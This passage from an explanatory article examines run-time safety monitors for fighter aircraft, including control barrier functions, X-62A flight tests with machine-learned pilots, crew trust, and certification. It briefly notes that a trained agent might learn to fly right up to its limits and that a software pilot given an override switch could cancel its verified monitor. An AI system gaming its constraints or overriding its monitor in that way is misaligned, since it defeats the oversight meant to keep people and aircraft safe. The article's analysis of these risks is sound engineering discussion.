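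| Dive angle | Latest takeover that works | Highest takeover pilots accept | Takeover with fixed gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 25 m | 90 m | 110 m | Nuisance |
| 30° | 210 m | 400 m | 320 m | Acceptable |
| 60° | 750 m | 1,075 m | 555 m | Crash |

Altunkaya and Özkol therefore vary the gains with the aircraft's bank, pitch and speed. They chose the gains with an optimisation that rewards a hard, sustained pull and a lowest point close to a 100 m buffer. Their design saved 849 of 850 F-16s in simulation, with an average lowest point of 100 m.

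The 850 runs are good evidence that a barrier function can act late and hard, but weaker evidence that the design is "nuisance-free". All of them began nose-down over flat ground, so they could not show how often the system would interrupt ordinary low flying. The study judged takeovers by how closely the command matched an ideal shape, and no pilot assessed them. When a simulated pilot kept pushing towards the ground, the commands flickered on and off.

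A related design has flown on the X-62A, with a human at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blended the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn:

$$\text{command} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{pilot} + \lambda\times\text{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the computer's share $\lambda$ grows as that margin shrinks. In September 2024 the team flew 14 test points over five flights, with a floor at 18,700 feet. Pilots tried to break through the floor, the ceiling and the edge of the permitted airspace. The aircraft stayed within all three, but it exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g.

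Singletary and colleagues list as a limitation that the blending at the floor began "relatively far from the boundary." When the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bobbed up and down. A sharper blend would reduce both effects but leave the pilot less control near the limit, where the team wanted to preserve it. That reason for preserving control does not apply to a software pilot. So far, though, the barrier functions have supervised a software pilot only in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested them on a model of the X-62A flown by a neural network.

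### When the supervised pilot is software

The 1.5-second nuisance budget came from test pilots' comfort. A machine-learned pilot does not get annoyed and cannot turn the monitor off, so designers could in principle let the monitor act earlier than it would with a human pilot. But a needless takeover still interrupts the mission. A fighter that pulls up three seconds early may lose the dogfight, and whoever is responsible for the mission can remove a monitor that disrupts it too much.

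Developers can reduce these interruptions by training agents with the limits. When test pilots found that Shield AI's agents closed too aggressively for a gun shot, engineers added a limit on closing speed to the agents' training, and later flights were safer. But an agent trained with a limit might learn to fly right up to it, much as some F-16 pilots felt more comfortable flying lower with Auto GCAS.

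Faults in the monitor are a harder problem. An F-16 pilot who sees clear air ahead can cancel a false pull-up with a paddle switch. If a machine-learned pilot had that switch, unverified software could override the verified monitor. Without the switch, it could not cancel a pull-up triggered by a false hill in the database. The certification proposal for light aircraft assumes that pilots will escape most of the dangers a false takeover creates, but that assumption does not hold for a machine-learned pilot unless a crew is watching and has time to judge.

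Safety pilots on the X-62A had time to avoid the ground, but far less time to avoid other aircraft. If the 10,000-foot minimum was measured above the terrain, a safety pilot in a 60-degree dive at 250 metres per second would have had about ten seconds to start a 5-g pull-out. Kohler reports nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, two aircraft on a collision course would have been 1.1 seconds from impact at that distance, too little time for a human to notice that a monitor had failed and respond.

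Test planners can restrict the flying so that a human pilot remains a useful safeguard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned test in which a neural network would fly in formation with another aircraft. The plan allows flights only in clear weather and within an altitude band that rules out hitting terrain, with a safety pilot ready to take over. An operational fighter flying at 200 feet in cloud would have none of these advantages.

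### Do the crews trust it?

DARPA's dogfighting programme aimed to increase human trust in autonomous aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). The accounts of the X-62A flights include pilots' impressions but no trust scores, so they can't be compared with the three years of surveys on Auto GCAS. The crews did leave the agents in control. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A in 2024, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

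Gray's remarks suggest that crews trusted the safety trips rather than the agents. Gray told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots", but that the trips protected the aircraft so well that every test flight counted as low risk. Gray's confidence in the trips is little evidence of whether pilots would fly beside an agent that had no such limits. General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, warned that fighter pilots would resist robotic wingmen unless they were satisfied that the aircraft were safe to fly with.

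### What regulators will accept

In April 2024 the test pilot school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, told reporters that there was no path to certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Regulators have since begun to create one, starting with less ambitious uses. EASA's first formal proposal on AI, in November 2025, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2) (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025).

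A machine-learned pilot that flies without supervision would fall under Level 3, "advanced automation". EASA has explored that level, along with reinforcement learning, only in a draft concept paper. In 2026 EASA set out the evidence it expects for machine learning, including controls on the training data, because a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

The technical standard has taken longer than planned. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on machine learning since 2019, and its draft, ED-324, went out for comment in August 2025. At the time, the two bodies aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target of 31 December 2026.

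Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the FAA has also issued initial guidance. They report that existing methods have proved workable for some machine-learned systems up to software Level C, such as runway sign recognition, but that more critical systems need new methods. TCAS II's advisory software is already at the stricter Level B. In-flight monitoring would not be enough on its own, since a review they cite found that it meets only some of the certification objectives.

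Engineers can give a hard guarantee for a neural network when they already have a table of right answers to check it against. The cost table behind ACAS X is too large for current aircraft computers, but a neural network can stand in for most of it. The engineers compare the network with every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a small extra table, which the computer consults first. In simplified versions of ACAS X, the network was right for at least 97% of entries and the extra table covered the rest. The combined system therefore matches the original at every point in the table, though not necessarily between points. Nobody has such a table for a dogfight, so a machine-learned fighter pilot has to depend on limits that act in flight.
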